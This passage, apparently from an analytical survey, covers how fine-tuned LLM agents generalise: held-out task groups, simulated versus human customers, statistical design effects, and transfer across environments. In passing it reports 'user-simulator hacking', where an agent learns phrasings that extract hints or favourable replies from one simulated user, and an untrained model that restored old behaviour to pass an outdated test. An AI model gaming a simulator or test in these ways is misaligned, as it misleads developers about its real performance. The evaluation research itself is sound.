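| ScienceWorld | Ministral 3-8B | 14.4% → 38.8% | 5.1% → 15.6% |

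Training Qwen2.5-7B on some groups of ALFWorld tasks raised its success rate on those groups by 51 percentage points. It did not help on the held-out groups, where the model solved 14 of 61 tasks before training and 13 afterwards. The other two models improved on the held-out groups, but from close to zero. Part of what they learned was probably how to write a valid command, which every group of tasks requires.

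The held-out groups are also harder, judging by the scores before training, so unfamiliarity might not be the whole explanation. The official test consists of the same 134 tasks, and the agent scored 94.1% on it after training on all six groups, so it failed about eight tasks. Even if all eight were in the three harder groups, the agent would have solved 53 of those 61 tasks, or 87%. Difficulty therefore explains little of the fall to 21%. Some of the fall may be due to less training data, because training on three groups used only about half as much.

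When Ferraz and colleagues inserted two recorded runs from the held-out groups into the prompt, the fine-tuned agent solved 70.5% of the held-out tasks. When its training examples had also included retrieved runs, so that it had practised using them, it solved 90.2%. These scores measure how well an agent learns from examples, not how well it copes without them. But they show that the model had lacked knowledge of the procedure rather than the ability to carry it out.

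The held-out groups differed little from the familiar ones. The rooms, kinds of object and possible commands stayed the same, and the harder tasks often combine steps that occur in the easier ones. For example, heating an apple and putting it on a table differs from cleaning an apple and putting it on a table only in the appliance used. This small change still removed most of the agent's success, which shows how close the official "unseen" test was to the agent's training data.

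The post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that this is the normal situation. Its example is a network that learns to recognise forks. A test with known forks seen from new angles is in distribution. A new fork of a similar design is slightly out of distribution, and the post places most evaluations at about this distance. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a transparent table and against the light, is much further out. The post also points out that the direction of the difference matters. If a network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls within that range, but a six-tined fork falls outside it, even if its material, shape and angle are familiar.

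The post offers an analogy rather than a survey of evaluations, and it is mainly about ethical judgement, but its claim fits ALFWorld well. New tasks from the familiar groups are like the new fork of a similar design. Heating an object instead of cleaning it is a step further from training along one dimension, and moving the agent to a different simulator with different commands would take it further still.

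Held-out data can mislead even within the familiar groups if the test uses recorded runs. Ferraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B for up to 50 passes through the data. Its loss on held-out recordings, which is the −log π of SFT, reached its minimum within the first few passes and then rose, which developers usually take as a signal to stop. But the agent's success rate when it carried out tasks itself often kept rising much later in training, on both familiar and held-out groups. If the shop evaluated its agent only by its agreement with recorded conversations, it might choose a worse version even for customers exactly like its current ones.

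### Known users, new users and new kinds of user

Even when a split separates tasks, the same people can appear in both training and test. Many of the shop's customers have written more than once, so a random split puts some of a customer's conversations in training and others in the test. The agent may have learned that one regular customer always wants refunds as store credit and that another writes "the black one" when she means the office chair. Testing it on their other requests measures how well it serves people it has already learned about.

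To find out how the agent serves people whose conversations it wasn't trained on, the shop has to keep every conversation with certain customers out of training. If the shop picks those customers at random, they are new users of a known kind, because they come from the same customer base and write similarly. A new kind of user differs from that customer base in a way that matters to the conversation. For example, the shop might start selling abroad or get its first customers who dictate their messages.

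Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, measured how much an agent's success can vary with the kind of user. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play customers in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. GPT-4o succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although only 22 of these participants spoke African American Vernacular English. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

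The differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of conversations in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, compared with 49.2% and 41.0% for the two American groups. A tester who assumed that users abroad would be harder for the agent would have missed the larger gap within the United States. Testing is therefore needed to establish which users count as a new kind for an agent.

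Such a gap is easy to miss in an average over new users of a known kind. If 5% of the shop's customers spoke the second dialect and the rest spoke the first, the two rates above would give an overall success rate of 50.0%, only 0.6 points below the rate for the majority. GPT-4o had not been trained on either group in this experiment, so the gap came from its general training. Fine-tuning on the majority's conversations could widen or narrow the gap, and testing on a random held-out share of those conversations would not show which.

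### When one model plays every customer

RL needs far more conversations than people can supply, so developers usually have a language model play the customer, and they often use the same model again for the test. *AutoForge* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2025) generated ten artificial environments with 1,078 tasks and trained an agent in them with GPT-4.1 as the customer. It then tested the agent on three benchmarks, including τ-bench and its successor τ²-Bench, under the official settings, which also use GPT-4.1 as the customer. The tasks and databases changed between training and test, but the same model played the customer, with the same phrasing patterns and way of releasing information. *LOGIGEN* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer in both training and testing.

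When Cai and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 to play the customer in τ²-Bench, their agent's success rate rose from 74.8% to 76.3% on retail tasks, from 62.0% to 63.5% on airline tasks and from 76.3% to 90.4% on telecom tasks. The customer also has tools in the telecom tasks, and they attribute the large increase there to GPT-5 making fewer mistakes with them. They conclude that the usual test had underestimated their agent.

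This result shows that the score depends on both the agent and the customer. It does not show whether the agent had adapted to GPT-4.1, because a better customer can raise any agent's score, even if the agent has lost some of the advantage it had with the customer it trained with. Separating the two effects would also require testing the base model with GPT-5 as the customer and comparing the gains from training with each customer.

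*LOGIGEN* gives more direct evidence that agents adapt to a simulated user. It compared two training runs that differed in the simulated user's temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's replies vary. At a temperature of 0.1, the user was almost deterministic, and the agent's training reward rose faster and further than at 1.0. However, that agent's performance on τ²-Bench deteriorated, while the agent trained with the more varied user held up. The paper calls this "user-simulator hacking", in which the agent learns which phrasings get extra hints or favourable replies from one particular model.

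The most informative comparison is in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of one small model by RL and varied only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. Another was the same language model, first trained to imitate people's messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The assistants then received held-out requests, and language models scored their conversations from 0 to 100.

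| Who plays the user in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Imitator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second imitator, new to both assistants | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Scores in different rows are not comparable, because some users are easier to please. In the first row, the two trained assistants score almost the same. If Suh and colleagues had tested the first assistant only in the usual way, on new requests with its training user, they would have seen a gain of 20 points and no sign of a problem. With either of the other users, the first assistant scored almost 10 points lower than the second. In a related comparison, the gap between an assistant trained with a role-player and one trained with the imitator widened as conversations with the imitator grew longer. Suh and colleagues compare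 this to the way errors compound in imitation learning.

They then recruited 283 people, who worked on a piece of writing for at least five turns and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained model, which is indistinguishable from chance, so its 20 points had no detectable value to real users. The assistant trained with the imitator won 58.1%. The tasks involved no tools and the assistant had only 3 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for an agent like the shop's.

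Testing agents with several unfamiliar user simulators is an easy improvement on reusing the one from training. *MIMESIS* (2026) evaluated its agents with nine simulators that had played no part in training. Replacing GPT-5.5 with a specially trained simulator as the training user improved the agents' overall score with all nine, so the gain is unlikely to come from the quirks of a single simulator. But all nine are language models and could still differ from people in the same ways.

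### Simulated and real customers

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had yet directly compared how simulated and human users behave in conversation. Studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues made this comparison in customer service, and both found that simulated customers are a poor substitute for human ones.

In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent was GPT-5.2, and 31 models each played the customer in the same 165 tasks that people attempted. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. The transcripts suggest that this is because simulated customers are easier to help. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short and 49.0% were polite, compared with 29.0% and 15.3% of people's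 messages. A person may write only that she needs help with a return, while simulated customers tend to give their name, e-mail address, order number and date at once. Simulated customers also express less annoyance when something goes wrong. The agent therefore gets little practice in asking for missing information or calming a customer down.

A lower success rate does not make a simulator realistic. Four models specially trained to imitate people or play characters produced success rates below the human figure, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, belongs to the same family of methods as the imitator that Suh and colleagues found so useful. Imitating people's chat messages seems to produce a good partner for open-ended conversation, but not necessarily a simulated customer who can keep track of a flight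 booking and its conditions. Zhou and colleagues also tried rewriting the prompt for GPT-5-mini in light of their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index.

Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those that GPT-4o never completed in five attempts with a simulated customer to those that it always completed, so the average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. The average with speakers of Standard American English was 50.6%, but at individual levels the two rates differed by 11.7 points on average. Among all American participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of conversations about the tasks that it had never completed in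 simulation. Part of that difference is a selection effect, because the success rate on a task chosen for failing five times out of five cannot fall when the task is repeated. Selection does not explain the result at the 60% level, where the success rate with people was only 39.0%, although three tasks per level is a small sample.

Agreement between average scores therefore does not validate a simulator for the shop. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then running a smaller test with people that covers each domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The tester can then check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

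### How much evidence is in a thousand conversations?

Suppose the shop reports a success rate of 80% over 1,000 test conversations. If the conversations were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But suppose they came from only ten customers, with 100 conversations each. Some customers explain themselves more clearly than others, so conversations with the same customer tend to turn out alike, and each additional one provides less new information than an independent conversation would.

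The within-user correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between users. At a success rate of 80%, the variance of a single outcome is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If ρ is 0.2, the variance between users is 0.032, so users' success rates typically differ from the average by about 18 percentage points.

For k users with m conversations each, the variance of the overall success rate is

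σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km)

where σ² is the variance of one outcome. The bracket, called the design effect, arises because each outcome is correlated with the m − 1 others from the same user. Here it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 1,000 conversations therefore carry as much information as 1,000 / 20.8, or about 48, independent ones, and the standard error is √(0.16 / 48), or 5.8 points. With only ten users, a 95% confidence interval should also use the wider t-distribution, and it then runs from about 67% to 93%.

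| Users | Conversations each | Total | Equivalent independent conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 36 | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 357 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

With ten users, the effective number of conversations cannot exceed k/ρ = 50, however many conversations they have. Going from 100 conversations to 10,000 with these ten users reduces the standard error by only one point. Spreading 1,000 conversations over 100 users instead of ten cuts it by almost two thirds. These figures assume ρ = 0.2, and the shop would have to estimate ρ from its own data.

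The studies with human participants allowed for correlated results. Each participant in the study by Seshadri and colleagues attempted four tasks, and the analysis used generalised estimating equations, a form of regression that permits results from the same person to be correlated. Suh and colleagues had at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, but these came from as few as 90 people. They calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole conversations instead of individual choices.

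The same problem is extreme when one model simulates every customer. The test then samples only one user's habits, and running more conversations can't show how the result would vary with another model. Seshadri and colleagues tried four models as the customer on all 115 retail tasks, with the same GPT-4o agent, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. The four rates have a standard deviation of about 4 points, part of which is ordinary variation between runs. A tester who ran thousands of conversations with only one of these models could have reported a much smaller standard error.

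Using the design effect to correct the standard error assumes that the ten customers are a random sample of the people the agent will serve. If the agent will only ever serve those ten, say because they are the shop's only wholesale buyers, the correction is unnecessary because differences between customers no longer add error to the estimate. The standard error is then √(0.16 × 0.8 / 1,000), or 1.1 percentage points.

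If the ten customers were also in the agent's training data and the agent will serve other people, no statistical correction will fix the estimate. Suppose the agent's true success rate is 80% with customers from training and 65% with new ones, because it has learned the habits of the customers it trained on. More conversations with the same ten bring the estimate closer to 80%. Correcting for the design effect widens the interval around 80%, but it runs from 67% to 93% and still excludes 65%. The 15-point difference is a bias, and the shop can't estimate it from this test because the test includes no new customers. If the shop instead held one conversation with each of 100 customers who were absent from training, it could expect a success rate of about 65%, with a standard error of 4.8 points.

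## How much do agents gain in environments they were not trained in?

Agents usually gain little in environments they were not trained in, and sometimes they lose ability they had before. A new environment changes the tools, the results and often the goal, so it is a bigger change than a new customer or a new kind of chore. Three studies from 2026 measured transfer to new environments, and they disagree about whether it is positive or negative. The table gives averages of their published scores, in percentage points.

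| Study | Model before the training under study | Gain in the training environment | Average change elsewhere | Range elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | +50.7 | +3.3 | −8.7 to +13.1 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | +41.5 | +3.4 | −18.3 to +18.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after brief RL | +35.6 | −9.5 | −19.4 to +1.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B after SFT | +36.3 | −4.4 | −8.0 to −1.9 |
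| Mehta and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B | +17.5 | +5.4 | +2.8 to +9.6 |

### An early warning from supervised fine-tuning

Fu, He and colleagues (2025) raised this concern earlier in *AgentRefine*, which examined agents that learn by SFT. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on Agent-FLAN, an existing collection of recorded runs that included ALFWorld, the household simulator. The agent completed 67.2% of ALFWorld tasks but only 1.1% of tasks in ScienceWorld, the simulated school laboratory, and none in a set of text adventure games. In ScienceWorld it looked for drawers and countertops, which belong to ALFWorld. Rewording ALFWorld's commands cut its success there to between 1.5% and 52.2%, depending on the wording, and the agent kept repeating the old command after each error.

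Fu and colleagues suspected that the agent had memorised correct runs and never learned to recover from wrong ones. They had GPT-4o invent a wide range of environments and play through them, making mistakes and correcting them. They trained their model to imitate the corrections but not the mistakes. It completed 14.4% of ScienceWorld tasks and 10.0% of the adventure games. In ALFWorld, which this model had not been trained in either, it completed 44.8%, and rewording the commands did not lower its success. When a smaller version was trained to imitate the mistakes too, its ScienceWorld success fell from 7.7% to 3.3%. Lauffer and colleagues later found the same effect in agents that repair software.

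These numbers compare training sets. They do not measure transfer, because the study gives no score for the raw Llama 3 that the models started from, only for the separate "Instruct" version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The Instruct version scored 7.8% in ScienceWorld, higher than the Agent-FLAN model.

### Small average gains and large swings

Xi and colleagues used RL to train an agent in one environment, tested it in five, and repeated this for each environment and for both sizes of Qwen2.5. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, a simulated shopping site; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions using a search engine; TextCraft, a text version of Minecraft crafting; and BabyAI, where the agent moves through a grid of rooms.

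Training on easy tasks carried over well to harder ones in the same environment. The researchers split each environment's tasks into easy and hard by how well the untrained 7B model did on them. Training that model only on easy tasks raised its score on hard tasks by an average of 39.7 points, compared with 45.0 points for training on hard tasks. On WebShop, training only on easy tasks raised the score on hard tasks from 17.4 to 77.5.

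Much less of the improvement carried over to other environments. The first row below gives the untrained 7B model's scores, and the other rows give the change after training. Brackets mark the environment each agent trained in.

| | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained score | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| Trained in WebShop | (+57.9) | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
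| Trained in SearchQA | +18.5 | (+14.9) | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| Trained in TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | (+47.3) | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| Trained in ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | (+65.4) | +5.9 |
| Trained in BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | (+21.8) |

Fifteen of the 20 changes outside the training environment are positive. The average change is 3.4 points, but it falls to 1.7 without BabyAI, where every agent improved. On SearchQA and ALFWorld, losses were as common as gains, and the average change was slightly negative. Xi and colleagues attribute this to uninformative feedback and strict rules about which commands are valid. ALFWorld, for example, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens." The study's earlier abstract called the transfer "weaker", but the version that appeared at the ICML conference, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls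 it "unstable", which the table supports.

The largest gain plausibly came from learning to search, a skill that both environments need. In one WebShop run, the untrained agent pasted the customer's entire request into the search box and got irrelevant products. The agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right item.

The largest loss, which is harder to explain, was in WebShop, where the 7B agent's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Of the five environments, only BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues concluded from reading the runs that the agent had learned to rely on the list and could no longer work out valid actions without it. But the 3B agent trained on the same lists improved on WebShop, from 15.3 to 28.4, and the 7B agent improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also provide no list. Reliance on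 the lists may still have caused the 7B agent's fall on WebShop, but then something else must have prevented a similar fall in the other cases. Training agents in a version of BabyAI without the lists would test this explanation, but the study did not do so.

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in two environments in succession, covering all 20 possible ordered pairs. The score in the first environment fell by only 2.0 points on average, which supports their claim that the agent kept its earlier skill. They also claim that it learned the new skill at least as well as an agent trained on it alone. This overstates the result, because the score in the second environment was on average 2.3 points lower than after training there alone, and it matched or exceeded that level in only five of the 20 cases.

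Agents trained in two environments also gained barely more in unseen environments than agents trained in one. Across the 20 sequences, they scored 3.8 points above the untrained model in the remaining three environments, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. Training in BabyAI again did harm, lowering a TextCraft-trained agent's WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0. The order of training mattered too. The agent scored 40.6 on TextCraft after training in BabyAI and then SearchQA, but 25.0 after training in the reverse order.

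Training in all five environments one after another gave about the same results as training on a random mixture of them. Both methods produced an agent that did well in all five, but they left no untrained environment in which to measure transfer.

### Losses outside the training environment

Liu and colleagues worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so the researchers could not have detected a decline there. To address this, they prepared two starting policies. The "RL start" received 20 steps of RL on WebShop. The "SFT start" was fine-tuned on expert runs from ScienceWorld and a smaller number of runs that the RL start had produced in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then gave each start 150 steps of RL in one environment and tested it in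 the others, averaging the results over three repetitions.

Scores outside the training environment fell in 16 of 18 comparisons. Part of the difference from the previous study remains when the pair of environments is the same. After training in ALFWorld, Xi and colleagues' 7B agent gained 5.7 points on WebShop, while Liu and colleagues' agents lost 19.2 points from the RL start and 7.8 from the SFT start.

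Some of these losses are forgetting. The RL start had a 34.4% success rate on WebShop because of its 20 steps of practice there, and RL on Sokoban reduced that rate to 15.0%. The Qwen models in the other study had received no such practice, so they had no recently acquired skill to lose. But scores also fell, by 4.3 points on average, in the seven comparisons where the test environment was not used to prepare the start.

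Some training environments did more harm than others. Liu and colleagues ranked them by how well agents trained in them performed elsewhere, then identified two properties that could explain the order: state richness and planning complexity. State richness is the amount of information the agent has to process, which they estimated by the average number of characters in a state. Planning complexity is the difficulty of putting together a long sequence of actions, which they estimated by the average number of steps, counting every failed run as 50 steps.

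| Training environment | Rank for performance elsewhere, SFT start | Characters per state | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 2 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 3 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 4 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

Four environments are too few to establish a correlation. The rank correlation with performance in other environments is 0.4 for the number of characters and 0.6 for the number of steps. Of the 24 possible orderings of four items, 9 would give a correlation of at least 0.4 and 5 would give at least 0.6. Liu and colleagues themselves call the evidence indicative. The number of characters is also a crude measure of information, since a Sokoban state is long partly because it lists every wall of a six-by-six grid separately. The ranking is still evidence against the intuitive idea that realistic training environments transfer best. Training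 on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, reduced performance in the ScienceWorld laboratory less than training in the ALFWorld household did, even though ALFWorld looks more like ScienceWorld.

Larger gains in the training environment did not explain the ranking either. When the researchers trained agents on Sokoban for twice as long, the agents' gain on the puzzle rose from about 36 points to 68, more than ALFWorld-trained agents had gained on ALFWorld tasks. The Sokoban agents' performance in other environments still compared well with that of agents trained in ALFWorld or WebShop.

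### Adding irrelevant text, warming up and reasoning

To test whether the correlation was causal, Liu and colleagues made the states richer without changing the tasks. In about half of the training runs, they inserted irrelevant sentences: a cracked bowl near the sink in ALFWorld, advertisements in WebShop, rubble outside the reachable area in Sokoban. Performance in environments the agents were not trained in improved in 11 of 15 comparisons, with an average gain of 2.8 points. Training without the extra text had lowered performance by 6.8 points in the same comparisons, so the added text recovered about two fifths of the loss.

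This is better evidence than the ranking, because only the text differed between the two sets of agents. But the inserted sentences also varied at random, so the agents may have benefited from the variety, or from practice at ignoring distractions, rather than from the amount of information.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for one of these effects. For training in ALFWorld from the RL start, its table lists a relative improvement of 32.6%, but its text gives 7.0%. Applying the paper's formula to the table's success rates gives 19.9%. The 7.0% is the correct figure for the SFT start, so the text may use it here by mistake.

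The SFT warm-up protected the skills it covered but made others easier to lose. After RL on Sokoban, success on WebShop, which the warm-up covered, fell from 38.3% to 34.0% for the SFT start and from 34.4% to 15.0% for the RL start. After RL on WebShop, success on Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover, fell from 14.1% to 9.0% for the SFT start but stayed at about 12.5% for the RL start. The ALFWorld and WebShop runs in the warm-up came from the model itself and included failures, so even unfiltered practice seems to make a skill more durable.

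Writing out reasoning before each action sometimes had a large effect. When training started from the SFT model, an agent trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 30.5% of WebShop tasks if it reasoned during both training and testing, and in 1.0% if it reasoned in neither. An agent trained in Sokoban from the same start succeeded in 20.0% of ALFWorld tasks with reasoning and 9.2% without. Its gain on Sokoban was larger without reasoning (60.7 points, compared with 35.7), so testing only on Sokoban would have made the agent that generalised worse look better.

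The pattern has exceptions, since agents trained in WebShop did better on Sokoban without reasoning. The comparison also lacks scores for the starting policies without reasoning. These policies may already do worse on WebShop without it, in which case training would not explain the whole difference. The paper summarises several of these declines as more than 200%, but a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%, so the raw rates are more reliable.

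### Gains on five outside benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues used a much larger model and much more varied tasks. The model has 122 billion parameters, of which about 10 billion are active at a time. The 363 training tasks covered 27 categories of professional work with spreadsheets, calendars, file systems, browsers and command lines, and a successful run typically took 30 to 40 turns. Before this training, the model rarely completed a task, so they first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring runs by another open model, Kimi K2.6, and then trained it with RL on the same tasks.

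| Test | Kind of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 held-out tasks | Same as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across many applications | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to existing software | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Correct use of tools | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult command-line work | 44.9% | 47.7% |

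The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is the most interesting, because none of the training tasks involved software engineering. Mehta and colleagues compared the agent's behaviour on 731 of these tasks before and after training. After training, it carried out a formal test in 73.3% of runs, up from 37.5%. It added 112 lines of code on average, down from 416, and a smaller share of its lookups repeated information it had already retrieved. Shorter patches are not necessarily better, but checking more and repeating less could help in many kinds of work.

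Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of runs in which the untrained model had failed and the trained one had succeeded, after Claude Opus 4.8 had looked for the point where each pair diverged. In one pair, the task was to change how a program treats certain characters, but an outdated test still checked for the old behaviour. The untrained model restored the old behaviour to pass the test, while the trained model recognised that the test was out of date. They sort the differences into four habits: setting the right intermediate goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, holding on to the original requirement during repairs, and checking the result. Because the pairs were chosen for the trained model's success, they illustrate these habits but can't show how common the habits are or whether they caused the gains.

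Part of the improvement may come simply from the agent learning to attempt tasks and finish them. The training reward encouraged this. Even if a run met fewer than half of the grader's criteria, it was guaranteed up to 0.40 for making several tool calls, using more than three different tools and finishing normally. In an earlier evaluation, the agent's success in Toolathlon's office category rose from zero to 16.5%, the largest rise of any category. The researchers did not train a comparison model without the guarantee. They did not directly reward testing code or writing short patches, so the guarantee is a less obvious explanation for those changes.

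The study rests on a single training run, so nobody knows how much the gains would vary if the researchers repeated it. Chance also affects scores more on the smaller benchmarks. Toolathlon has 108 tasks, so a gain of 9.6 points is about ten tasks. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6 points for Toolathlon and about 2 points for SWE-Bench Pro.

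Toolathlon was also not entirely new to the agent, because Mehta and colleagues modelled their training collection on it, reused some of its tool code and considered results on it when choosing the base model and the teacher. The agent therefore gained most on the benchmark with the closest known connection to its training. Excluding Toolathlon, the average gain on outside benchmarks is 4.4 points. All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells training environments and has a commercial interest in showing that training in them transfers.

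Two other reports also found gains outside the training environment, though they don't remove that concern. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, trained a model on simulated customer support. The model's score rose by 6.8 points on Toolathlon and by 7.4 on the retail part of τ²-Bench. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), also a developer's account of its own training, found that large-scale RL on programming tasks improved a model's performance on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning.

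### What could explain the disagreement?

The three studies differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot identify a cause. Experiments that change fewer things at a time are more informative.

Among small models, size makes little difference to gains outside the training environments. Xi and colleagues' 3B model gained an average of 3.3 points in other environments, and their 7B model gained 3.4. In *SEAL*, Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 by ordinary RL on 400 tasks from BFCL V3, a test of tool use over several turns. The 7B model gained 16.8 points on held-out BFCL V3 tasks and the 3B model gained 3.5, but both gained only about one point on BFCL V4 and τ²-Bench. Small models can do better with other training. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained 4B and 8B models on tasks that span several environments, and both improved even on the outside tasks that least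 resembled their training.

A large model doesn't guarantee transfer either. Fu and colleagues also trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on Agent-FLAN, and it completed 80.5% of ALFWorld tasks but 5.5% of ScienceWorld tasks. The same model trained on their own, more varied data completed 17.7% of ScienceWorld tasks. A model above 100 billion parameters may still gain more from the same RL than a small one does. Testing this would require training a small model on the 363 office tasks.

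There is better evidence that the starting policy affects how much agents gain. In the study by Liu and colleagues, changing only the starting policy reduced the loss on WebShop from 19.4 points to 4.3. *State2State* (2026) compared ways of using ScienceWorld to prepare a model for ALFWorld. Practice on ScienceWorld's ordinary tasks helped little, while a training stage built from states that an exploring agent had reached helped more.

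The family of the base model could also matter, because the studies that found gains used Qwen models and the one that found losses used Llama. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 40,000 mathematics demonstrations, and Gemma forgot far more of its other abilities. A larger Qwen model had written the demonstrations, so they probably fitted the way the smaller Qwen model already worked. That could explain the difference under SFT, but it does not explain Llama's losses under RL, where a model learns from its own attempts, which already fit the way it works.

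Overlap between interfaces probably accounts for some of the gains. Mehta and colleagues' training shared tool code with Toolathlon, and SearchQA and WebShop are both built around a search box. The clearest evidence comes from *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), which varied how an environment presents its tools and rules while keeping the task the same. After RL on a mixture of seven such variants, a 4B model gained 3.0 points on four established benchmarks when the benchmarks used those variants, but 0.3 points when they used others. In separate experiments on generated tasks, 65% and 71% of the gain from RL remained when the subject of the task was new. An unfamiliar interface thus seems to reduce the gains more than an unfamiliar subject does, although the two results come from different set-ups.

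Overlap with the training tasks cannot fully explain these results, however. In *CrossEnv*, closer resemblance to the training tasks did not consistently bring larger gains. Liu and colleagues' four environments all supplied lists of permitted actions, but scores still fell, so reliance on lists cannot explain those losses, though it might explain the BabyAI result. Mehta and colleagues' office tasks included command-line work, which may have helped with software, although an agent can know how to enter commands without knowing to test its code.

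The type of reward shows no consistent effect on gains in new environments. In the study by Xi and colleagues, WebShop and BabyAI gave partial credit, while the other environments rewarded only complete success. Training with partial credit improved the 7B model's performance in other environments by 0.8 points, compared with 5.2 points for training that rewarded only complete success. For the 3B model, the gains were 3.8 and 3.0 points respectively. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding intermediate progress made each trajectory 1.4 to 2.1 times as useful, but did not change how performance grew with the number of environments.

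The feedback an agent reads after a mistake may matter more than the reward. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that guesses two airport codes, receives the message that no route exists and gives up. Ordinary RL gives this run a reward of zero, and the next attempt starts from the same uninformative message. In their method, a program identifies the type of error during training and adds a hint, such as to resolve a missing prerequisite before trying again. Training also gives more weight to runs with errors that the agent could have corrected. The tools and the reward stay the same, and the agent gets no hints in the test. The 7B model gained 3.5 points on BFCL V4 and 4.7 on τ²-Bench with this method, instead of about one point on each. These results come from one run per method, but they fit the earlier finding of Fu and colleagues that learning to recover from errors helps in unfamiliar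 environments.

The remaining difference between these studies is how broad the training was. Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained each agent in one environment at a time, while Mehta and colleagues mixed 27 categories of work, often with several applications in a single task. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* compared the returns from adding environments, tasks and trajectories in 21 settings. In every setting, adding environments brought the largest returns and adding trajectories the smallest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted exponents were 0.36 for environments, 0.23 for tasks and 0.09 for trajectories. Repeating the same tasks can even harm performance. Mehta and colleagues' agent did not improve after a second pass through its 363 training tasks, and it was worse after a third.

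Training breadth is therefore the most promising explanation for the gains on outside benchmarks, but the evidence that it improves transfer is still indirect. In Xi and colleagues' experiments, adding a second training environment gave only 0.4 more points in environments the agent had not seen. Two environments may be too few, or these may have been the wrong two, since agents trained on any sequence that included BabyAI tended to do worse on WebShop.

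## Which changes make a fine-tuned agent fail?

Fine-tuned agents cope well with superficial changes, such as a new format for results. They fail far more often when a change contradicts something they learned in training, for example when a familiar tool does a new job or a task has no solution.

Several studies keep the environment the same and alter one feature at a time to find which changes make a fine-tuned agent fail. Moving the agent to a new environment cannot show this, because the tools, results and goals all change together.

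### A map service with twelve tools

Lv and colleagues built a simulated map service for Beijing. Some of its twelve tools find a place's coordinates from its name, its telephone number from its coordinates, or its name from its telephone number. Others calculate distances and ticket prices. The researchers replaced all names and telephone numbers with random strings so the model could not answer from memory. Each task takes one to six steps.

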